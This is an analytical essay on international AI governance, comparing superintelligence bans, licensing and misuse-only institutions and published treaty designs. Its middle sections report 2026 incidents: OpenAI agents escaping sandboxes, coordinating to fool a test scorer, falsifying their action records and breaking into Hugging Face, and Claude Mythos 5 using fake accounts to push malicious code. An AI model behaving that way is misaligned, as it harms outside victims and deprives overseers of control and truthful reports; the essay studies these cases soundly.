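Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed banning superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). An American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban it permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News) compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In Britain, more than 70 members of the Commons and the Lords asked Burnham to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence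 ban, No 10 says no*). Two months later, Burnham proposed a compact on human control that was much closer to assurance than to a ban.

Many people accept the danger without wanting a ban. In November 2026 *Qiushi* itself published an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. MIRI would agree with all of that. But the essay recommends safety red lines, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and does not call for the halt or the intrusive inspections. It would leave industry room to experiment and let each country choose its own model of regulation. It also suggests that governments build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive subjects such as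 disaster relief.

It is unclear how far the essay reflects government policy. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the forum writer jacquesthibs reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but adds that some may read it as the journal's own opinion. Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

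### Would governments sign?

MIRI concedes that the political will for its treaty does not exist. The two countries that would have to run it would also give up the most, and one of them, the United States, told the UN in September that it rejects global regulation of AI.

Supporters reply that policies often look impossible until a crisis or a near miss, and that governments could reach a loss-of-control treaty in stages. MIRI suggests that the first stage include a promise about misuse, with the United States and China agreeing not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each would also begin tracking its own chips. Later they would warn each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits.

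The United States and China moved slightly in this direction in November. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, though China's account of the meeting adds little detail. Such an agreement is still far from letting Chinese inspectors veto a US training run.

Scher argues that superintelligence would destroy its builder. This could give rivals a reason to cooperate, but only if they believe it. A government that put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand, and expected the winner to dominate the world, would have a strong incentive to sign a treaty and then cheat. More evidence about how advanced systems behave could therefore help a treaty as much as better diplomacy. The July break-in made the danger easier to picture, but it did not show that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

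Miotti points out that people were also pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is good evidence that hostile governments can accept inspections, but weaker evidence that a ban on superintelligence would work, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear regime has survived those failures, whereas MIRI's reasoning implies that a single failure would end a ban on superintelligence.

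### Would the limits hold?

Better algorithms also threaten the ban, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations while the treaty's thresholds stay fixed. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the training needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP would match a present-day run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could then reach in a week a level of ability that would take it two years today, and the ban depends on that delay. If the requirement fell by a factor of six each year, the same hundredfold drop would take about two and a half years.

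The technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds, and it would test models from monitored runs to decide when. But it would then have to find smaller clusters. MIRI thinks inspectors can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, is unsure about 1,000, and expects serious difficulty below 100, where its own limit of 16 chips already falls. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold. Another jump of that size would leave the technical body little time to react.

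The treaty's survival therefore depends on the research ban, which Scher calls one of the plan's weak points because it is hard to verify. Data centres are easier to detect because they need power lines and cooling, whereas a few people could develop a better training method in secret. The chip rules might sustain a halt for several years with fairly good verification, but a halt lasting decades would have to rely mostly on the rules that are hardest to check.

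AI systems that do research make this even harder. The draft lets people keep running existing models, on the judgement that those of August 2025 were not obviously capable of greatly speeding up the creation of superintelligence. Companies have since aimed for more capable models. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. If permitted models could do forbidden research, inspectors would have to monitor what people used them for, which MIRI warns might be impossible. In the conference version of the paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still think the plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they repeat that advances in AI could weaken it.

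Miotti accepts that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, and concludes that governments must act quickly. That is a good reason to start early, but the thresholds would still become less effective over time. Assurance has a similar problem. A regulator can test a model directly instead of guessing its abilities from the size of its training run, but only if the developer applies for a licence, and a small group with a few dozen chips might never apply.

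## The case that preventing misuse is enough, and what the 2026 incidents say about it

Licensing and a ban would each create a new kind of inspector for a danger that has not yet caused a catastrophe. Some people doubt that the world needs such inspectors. They think a body that stopped people from using AI to do harm would cover the dangers that diplomacy can reduce, and that courts and computer security staff could deal with the accidents.

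Four arguments point towards this conclusion. Few people hold all of them, and some who hold one would reject the conclusion itself.

### Four reasons to stop at misuse

The most familiar argument is that hostile people certainly exist, while an AI system that escapes control and causes a catastrophe may never exist. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually as people and organisations found uses for them. They expect AI to take decades to do the same, with people mostly staying in control, and they find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a speculative risk, because nobody knows whether its true probability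 is above zero. They want governments to reduce that uncertainty before taking drastic measures. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they argue, restrictions designed for a superintelligence will make things much worse.

This reasoning gives only weak support for a misuse inspectorate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, or preparing society to withstand harm, and a government can make its hospitals and power grids more resilient without controlling who owns chips. But anyone who accepts their reasoning would want scarce diplomatic effort to go to the kinds of harm that have already occurred.

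Another argument is that AI agents might attack people, but that stopping them doesn't require special defences. A power company that repairs its software, limits what each account can reach and watches for strange traffic is harder to break into, whether the intruder is a spy or a runaway agent. A laboratory that screens orders for dangerous DNA can refuse one without knowing who or what placed it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue similarly in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that a rogue agent is not inherently catastrophic, because it would have to do its damage by a particular route, such as hacking or biology, and people can defend each route.

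The argument from responsibility is that somebody always builds an AI agent and switches it on, so somebody can be held liable for what it does. If a company's agents break into a server, the victim can sue the company, much as it could if the company's lorry had damaged its building. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, say that liability for corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to act, without relying on a disputed theory of catastrophe. They were criticising a UN report and did not propose an international body for misuse. But if they are right, such a body could leave accidents to the courts and concentrate on people whom lawsuits cannot reach, such as foreign spies and anonymous criminals.

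Even people who fear loss of control might want to keep it out of a treaty for political reasons. Stewart objects to an IAEA for AI on the grounds that states act together only once they agree on what a threat consists of. This objection seems to favour a treaty about pathogens and cyberattacks. If diplomats insisted on adding a danger that many governments consider science fiction, they could end up with no treaty.

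### What the renamed safety institutes kept

Britain and the United States have already changed their language to emphasize misuse. Both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and gave it a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. That June the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

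The British institute nevertheless continued most of its work on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for research on preventing misalignment. In December 2025 it found that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. The briefing adds that experts disagree about whether and when this will become a significant risk. The institute also kept testing models for misalignment. The technical report *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes its methods.

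The American center kept less of this work and treated it as part of security. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center a role in research on how to control AI systems and interpret their inner workings. In January 2026 the center asked the public for advice on securing AI agents, and its list of risks included agents that pursue misaligned objectives without an attacker's help.

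The new names therefore support the political argument better than they support the other three, because they suggest that ministers find security easier to defend in public than safety. But the British institute's experts kept studying loss of control under the new name, so they probably did not think that work on misuse was enough.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face is a much harder test of the four arguments. It began in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), when OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training tasks, each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the sandboxes were connected to an internal store of software packages, and on 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file.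 Two weeks later, an agent used the store to reach the internet. Agents shared such tricks through what had become an unofficial message board.

A team at OpenAI noticed the board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package store and took it offline. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or grasp what it meant. Security staff removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the store, which also happened to erase the board. The company then resumed its hacking tests.

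In these tests, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and many of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. By 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks had rebuilt the message board. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control such models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found roughly 1,200 agents on the board, which accumulated more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran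 on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But some had found the research paper on ExploitGym online, and inferred from it that an automated scorer would also check how they had got each code. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer. Some looked for clues about it on Hugging Face, and on 10 July one of them found working login details that users had left exposed online. The next day agents broke into Hugging Face's servers through previously unknown flaws. About 700 agents took part in the attack. From 13 July agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of one of its research clusters.

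The agents gained nothing from the effort, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the code. They could have submitted their answers days earlier.

Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion by itself. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the attack the next day. The company admitted its part on 21 July. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

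Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which limits how far it can be relied on. The outside investigators took no payment and read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning, but they had only six days on site. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on the questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. There was far too much material to read by hand, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

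### Careless security, misaligned agents or a careless company

Many security specialists blame the OpenAI incident on negligence. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the escape. She thinks talk of rogue machines suits OpenAI because it excuses the company while making its products sound powerful. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* also draws a different lesson from the one OpenAI drew.

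OpenAI's findings largely support them. The company had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The tests also left out the instructions and filters used in the company's public products. When researchers restored the usual ChatGPT set-up, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold.

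Not everything that went wrong was a "basic" failure. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. Software that monitors an agent's reasoning is not a long-established network security precaution. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented this incident, but they say that keeping control of more capable agents is an unsolved research problem. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recalls the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used "normal accident" for failures that complicated, tightly connected systems produce even when competent people run them.

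The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the incident in a brief published on 21 September. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), accepts neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But the panel considers it more serious that current training methods may lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. If so, better security would stop particular attacks, but agents able to understand the security measures might plan ways around them.

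The transcripts strongly support this concern. OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the intended flaw. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but took part anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace soon joined it. At least a fifth of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of it. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the system's limits had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that the training had then unintentionally reinforced them. This habit later led its agents to break into another firm's servers.

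But the evidence does not show agents with a lasting plan to escape human control. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about faking records concerned fooling the automated scorer, never people. Some agents refused to join the attack, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data. The hundredfold drop also shows that their behaviour depended strongly on the setting. The summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

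Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson think the panel asked the wrong question. They argue that the system did not fail, because OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, which made harmful shortcuts the logical result. They also object to treating the agents' messages as evidence of motives, because a language model produces whatever text is plausible given its training and its input. The panel had said that it used words like "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for observable behaviour. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel's brief does not always do this, for instance when it describes agents as "willingly" risking their own rewards for the group.

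Tucker and colleagues' warning about language is fair, but it weakens the panel's case less than they suppose. Hugging Face's servers were compromised whether the messages expressed motives or only seemed to. Both the panel and its critics attribute the behaviour to what the company rewarded and allowed, and they mainly disagree about the remedy. The panel favours better safeguards and training methods, while Tucker and colleagues favour making companies pay.

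These explanations lead to different expectations about other organisations. If the behaviour resulted only from one company's carelessness, a more careful organisation using another company's model should face little risk of it. If ordinary training methods produce the behaviour, it should also appear elsewhere, as it did within days of OpenAI's admission.

### Mythos 5 at Britain's AI Security Institute

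On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had been testing whether AI models could be misused for cyberattacks, and had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran the same kind of hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), says the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real harm.

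The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. In the worst incident, the model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Instead it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs.

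AISI (2026) then investigated the security failure and the model's behaviour separately. This was sensible because a good sandbox should contain a model however it behaves, and an attempt to attack strangers is a problem even if the sandbox blocks it. In October, AISI published the results of replaying the test in a simulation where the model could not reach real people.

The replays tested whether the model could be excused for mistaking real people for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

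These results count against the view that OpenAI's carelessness explains everything. AISI, a government institute with no product to advertise, was using a model trained by a different company when it saw agents attack outsiders for the sake of a test. But the results still fit the security explanation, because AISI had also left the internet open and the filters off. It no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

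Newer models attacked less often in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises it may be under test. If the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test, their good results would be weak evidence of how they will act in ordinary use.

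### What a misuse-only body would have caught

Both accidents happened during tests for misuse. OpenAI and AISI wanted to know how well their models could hack, partly to keep such abilities from criminals, and each reduced the usual safeguards to find out. An international body that tested models only for misuse would need to run similar experiments, so it would have to guard against losing control of a model even if its founding treaty never mentioned that risk.

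As for the break-in at Hugging Face, the usual misuse controls would have found very little before the attack began.

| Misuse control | What it would have found at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Inventories of chips and data centres | Nothing, because OpenAI hid neither |
| Checks on customers | Nothing, because OpenAI's own staff launched the agents |
| Protection of model weights against theft | No theft, but perhaps the weak point in the network |
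| Investigation of cyberattacks | The break-in itself, and no person who had ordered it |

An international body that investigates cyberattacks could have helped. For five days after the attack on Hugging Face became public, the company did not know who was responsible, and a body with good contacts at every frontier developer might have found out sooner. But its investigation would have started when a victim complained, about six weeks after OpenAI's team saw the first signs. Some victims may not know to complain. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that details of an attack by OpenAI's agents on a software repository emerged only around September. And once investigators had established that nobody at OpenAI had intended the attack, a body concerned only with misuse would have had no reason to ask what the company's training had rewarded.

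Security audits come closest. An auditor trying to keep thieves away from a model's weights would examine the company's internal network and might have asked why sealed sandboxes could reach a service that was connected to the internet. Asking this could have prevented the whole incident. But such an audit is mainly meant to stop outsiders from getting in and employees from taking secrets out. To catch what happened in May, the auditor would also have had to treat the model as a possible intruder, and check that somebody was monitoring its reasoning and that the person who saw the warning signs could stop the training run. A body that does all this has taken on the safety mission, even if it is called something else.

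One misuse control made it harder for Hugging Face to fight off the attack. The company could not use the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic and had to use Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release to keep attackers from exploiting them. This is a reason to give trusted defenders better access, but it does not show that such limits are a mistake in general. Still, an institution that judged its rules only by how well they stopped criminals might not notice the problem.

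Supporters of a misuse-only body could reply that it doesn't need to catch accidents of this size. Scientific American reported that the disclosed damage was limited, and Hugging Face contained the attack without international help. OpenAI didn't wait for a treaty before pausing some training and keeping its largest planned run on hold. It also now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. These facts would settle the matter if future accidents were sure to be as small.

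### Is runaway AI still speculative?

The 2026 incidents have made the case that preventing misuse is enough much weaker, though they have not refuted it. For several days in July, OpenAI did not have reliable control over hundreds of its agents, mainly because nobody there knew what the agents were doing. That meets the UN panel's definition of loss of control. It was not an isolated event either, since The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

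A catastrophe from loss of control is still speculative, but so is the worst kind of misuse, since no terrorist has yet caused a pandemic with the help of AI. People who build an institution to prevent one are extrapolating from smaller cases, as Hendrycks and colleagues do from Aum Shinrikyo, so they cannot consistently rule out the same reasoning about runaway agents. Going from a hacked server to a superintelligence that seizes power requires a bigger extrapolation, and it depends on claims about future systems that sceptics reject. That could justify spending less on preventing loss of control, but hardly spending nothing.

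Kapoor and Narayanan now say that in their original essay they paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. They still think events support their broader view. They argue that society has time to adapt because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were bad at covering their tracks and far from able to do serious harm, and because the public reacted fiercely.

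This is the best remaining argument that preventing misuse is enough, but it depends on future agents being as easy to catch as these were. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. Nobody yet knows who is right. OpenAI's agents left a record of over a million entries, but they spent much of their time learning how to falsify records.

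### Do the same defences work?

Measures against misuse work well for protecting potential victims. Hugging Face would have been safer from both criminals and AI agents if its users had not left working login details on the internet. An international body that raised the general standard of computer security would reduce the dangers of both misuse and loss of control, and governments could agree to it without settling any argument about superintelligence.

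The argument fails inside the company that develops the model. Companies usually screen employees, limit their access and rely on their fear of dismissal or prison. None of these safeguards has a close equivalent for a model that the company has deliberately trained to hack and then run in tens of thousands of copies. The most effective safeguard in OpenAI's analysis was reading the agents' reasoning, which security staff can't do with people. Safety researchers worry that models may learn to hide their reasoning, and traditional security has no substitute if that happens.

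In their conclusion, Kapoor and Narayanan call the incidents primarily a security story, but they also want new research on controlling agents, practical tools based on it, and changes in how companies are run so that staff use those tools. They would put extra money into control before alignment because they expect it to achieve more. That is a view about how best to prevent loss of control, so it gives no reason to leave the problem out of an institution's work.

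### Can liability do the rest?

Developers are responsible for what their agents do, and the UN panel does not deny it. Holding the company responsible is also practical, because a court can order a company to pay but has no power over a model. It is much less clear whether existing law is sufficient. Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to say explicitly that AI companies are liable, which suggests that they do not think the law has settled the matter. According to Tucker and colleagues, the panel's brief lists difficult questions about who caused a loss, what counts as reasonable care, and what happens when the damage is more than one firm can pay.

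The question of reasonable care is an obstacle in this case. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the change was in the models' abilities. A defendant could cite that as evidence of ordinary care. It might not succeed, because courts sometimes find a whole industry careless, though only after the harm has happened. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, although few owners carried them at the time.

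Damages can deter carelessness and compensate a firm like Hugging Face. They would not help after a disaster that bankrupted the developer or destroyed the courts. They are also a poor remedy against governments, which run some of the riskiest tests and are often immune from lawsuits in other countries. If the British institute's agent had corrupted a foreign software project, the victims might have struggled to sue anyone. An international body could leave most ordinary accidents to national courts, but not the largest accidents or those that states cause.

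### Will states agree only on threats from enemies?

Several nuclear agreements contradict the strict version of this claim, because none of them required anyone to suspect an enemy of planning harm. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to guard against the accidental or unauthorised use of its own nuclear weapons, and to tell the other at once about an accident that risked setting off a war. After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected.

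Events in the autumn of 2026 also weaken the case for focusing on misuse alone. France called a Security Council meeting because of the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Britain made human control the first aim of its Manchester Compact. The July break-in also partly meets Stewart's condition, because it had a known victim and a published timeline. Misuse is not an easy subject for a treaty either. The United States has rejected global regulation of AI without making an exception for misuse, and its chip controls are national rules that it did not negotiate with China.

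A weaker version of the argument holds up. The 1971 and 1986 agreements obliged states to warn and help one another but gave foreign inspectors no right to enter missile bases or reactors. States have accepted such intrusive inspections mostly in arms control, where each side suspected the other of cheating.

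## How published proposals divide the two tasks

Proposals for international AI institutions rarely separate the powers for dealing with misuse from those for dealing with loss of control. Of seven prominent designs from 2023 to 2025, five name both dangers, and all five give them to the same body and enforce the rules in the same way. The IAEA, by contrast, uses adversarial inspections to count plutonium but cooperative expert visits to review reactors.

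Most of these designs predate the incidents of 2026, and their authors or successors have since changed some of them. They are still useful because anyone who drafts a mandate has to specify whom an institution may check and what it may do, while speakers at the UN can leave both vague.

### Institutions sorted by what they do

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models by function, such as building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies or sharing the benefits of AI. The categories don't depend on whether harm is intended, so an "enforcement" body could look for smuggled chips or check that a sandbox is secure. Maas and Villalobos also found that most proposals "do not develop the specific attributes an international institution would need".

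Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, also sort by function. The group included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as Yoshua Bengio, and it described four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on risks and opportunities, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps monitor whether they did.
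- A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or build advanced AI and give underserved societies access to it.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and the models they need for work on safety.

Each of the four institutions would deal with more than one danger. The Governance Organization would manage "misuse and accident risks" together. The Safety Project's researchers would try to make AI systems "reliable and less able to be misused", so the same laboratory would work on both problems.

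Ho and colleagues vary the organization's powers mainly according to how far governments trust one another. At the mild end, countries would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. If governments had reason to undercut each other's rules, the organization could check how well each country regulates its companies, or even inspect large data centres. Their chart of functions and aims lists monitoring as a "maybe" for safe development but a "yes" for managing rivalry between states. MIRI's draft treaty follows the same logic in using arms-control checks to guard against an accident.

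The Commission now has a rough counterpart in the UN's scientific panel on AI. Ho and colleagues warned that such a body would have little research to work from.

### One set of standards for accidents and misuse

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues describe how a standards body might make governments comply. They propose an International AI Organization that would "certify state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". It would refuse to certify a country that let its companies train powerful models without testing them. Certified countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include that country's AI, and might also stop selling it advanced chips.

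National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to see a developer's secrets. Poorer countries could ask the organization to monitor companies for them. The organization could also require every certified country to write the trade penalties into its own laws. Governments, which usually find it hard to act together against an offender, would then have to act together to waive the penalties.

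The standards would cover both accidents and misuse. Trager and colleagues keep the two together because, in their view, misuse "cannot be reliably distinguished from other uses at a technical level". For example, a security firm and a criminal gang might ask a model to find the same software flaw, and only the gang's request would be misuse. This is a good argument for testing a model's abilities once and using the results to address both accidents and misuse, but a weaker one for treating the two dangers alike afterwards. To tell identical requests apart, a regulator has to know who is making them, which testing the model cannot reveal.

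*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how one system could handle both dangers. The paper, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes that countries first agree on general aims and then negotiate detailed protocols on particular problems, as with the UN's climate convention. It describes "weaponization" and "loss of control" separately, then puts both into the first protocol.

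Under that protocol, governments would have to stop anyone within their control from building or using AI "that poses an unacceptable risk" to people worldwide, unless other countries had jointly authorised it. A council of governments would decide how much risk to accept, a scientific commission would estimate the risk of each type of system, and the rules would depend on the result:

- Systems with negligible risk would need no international rules.
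- Systems with manageable risk would need a licence. National regulators could issue it under common standards, which might include outside safety tests and protection against theft.
- Only a joint international laboratory could build and run riskier systems, so that companies and countries would not cut corners to beat each other.
- Nobody could build systems with unacceptable risk until adequate means of controlling them existed.

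An international agency would write the licensing standards, accredit national regulators and monitor both governments and companies. It could recommend penalties, but the council would decide on them.

The commission would combine the likelihood of a catastrophe with its severity, whatever the cause. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to stay below one in 10,000 a year. That kind of figure suits accidents better than misuse. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail, but the chance of a terrorist attack is harder to estimate because a terrorist who learns that one safeguard works will look for a way around it.

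The protocol divides the two tasks more than it acknowledges, because the same institutions would focus on different dangers depending on how AI develops. In one scenario, AI advances slowly and researchers learn to control it. The remaining international rules would then mostly concern misuse, such as protecting models from hackers and forbidding the open release of dangerous ones. In another, AI advances rapidly without reliable control. The joint laboratory and the ban would then matter much more, and even the laboratory would refrain from training the most powerful models it could.

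### Controlling chips to enforce safety

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds limits on chip exports as a stronger penalty. The paper, dated September 2024 but published in July 2025, proposes four mutually supporting institutions. National regulators would assess large training runs before they began. An International AI Agency would align the national rules and check that countries followed them. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The fourth institution would be a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies built frontier AI together.

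The agreement relies on chips going out of date quickly. A country that fell out with the agency could keep using its old chips, but within a few years its companies would struggle to compete. The organization that Trager and colleagues propose would certify countries, whereas Belfield's agency would monitor firms and data centres and might eventually inspect them. Inspectors could pick chips at random in the largest data centres and check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

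The mandate of Belfield's proposed agency adapts the IAEA's statute. The IAEA must ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help "in such a way as to further any military purpose". An earlier proposal by Nindler, which Maas and Villalobos quote, kept this clause for AI almost word for word. Belfield's agency would instead ensure that frontier AI "is not developed or deployed in an unsafe or insecure manner", which replaces a rule about the technology's purpose with one about how carefully people handle it. A government that built a hacking model to attack its neighbours would break a rule like the IAEA's, but it might satisfy Belfield's if it had tested the model thoroughly and guarded it well.

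Belfield also uses "safeguards" for both kinds of nuclear work, writing that if national institutes agreed on how to test AI models, their standard would resemble "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety". But IAEA safeguards inspectors check whether nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, not whether reactors are safe. The slip matters because these inspectors have rights of access that the IAEA's safety experts lack. A government could agree to "safeguards" for AI expecting visits from safety experts, and then have to admit inspectors.

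Belfield draws sharper distinctions when describing the joint allied project. A system is "secure" if outsiders cannot steal it, "safe" if its owners have tested it and shown it to be aligned, and "prone to misuse" if the owners might abuse it themselves, for example to undermine democracy. Belfield rates a purely national project best on security and worst on misuse. To guard against misuse, Belfield proposes that several democracies share control, so that no single government could easily turn the system against its own citizens. Such a separate remedy for misuse is rare in these proposals. Shared control would do less to reassure China, which Belfield would leave out of the project and does not expect to join the agency.

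Belfield hoped the agency would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, but Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from the names of theirs. The United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026, as Belfield expected, but there was no international agency whose approval a country could earn.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025) relies less on export controls and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty against both malicious use and malfunction. Above a set amount of training compute, a developer would have to pass audits of its model, its information security and its management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was too high. The security audit would be especially useful against theft, so this treaty comes closer than the others to having a separate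 check for misuse. But all the audits would apply above the same compute threshold, and failing any of them could lead to the same pause.

*New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum post about the treaty, explains how countries might check on one another. They could track chip shipments through customs and financial records, look for data centres by their energy use, and conduct routine or challenge inspections. National governments would remain responsible for enforcement, but an international body might do the inspecting to reduce suspicion between them. The scheme of Ho and colleagues uses foreign inspectors for the same reason.

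### Plans to stop superintelligence

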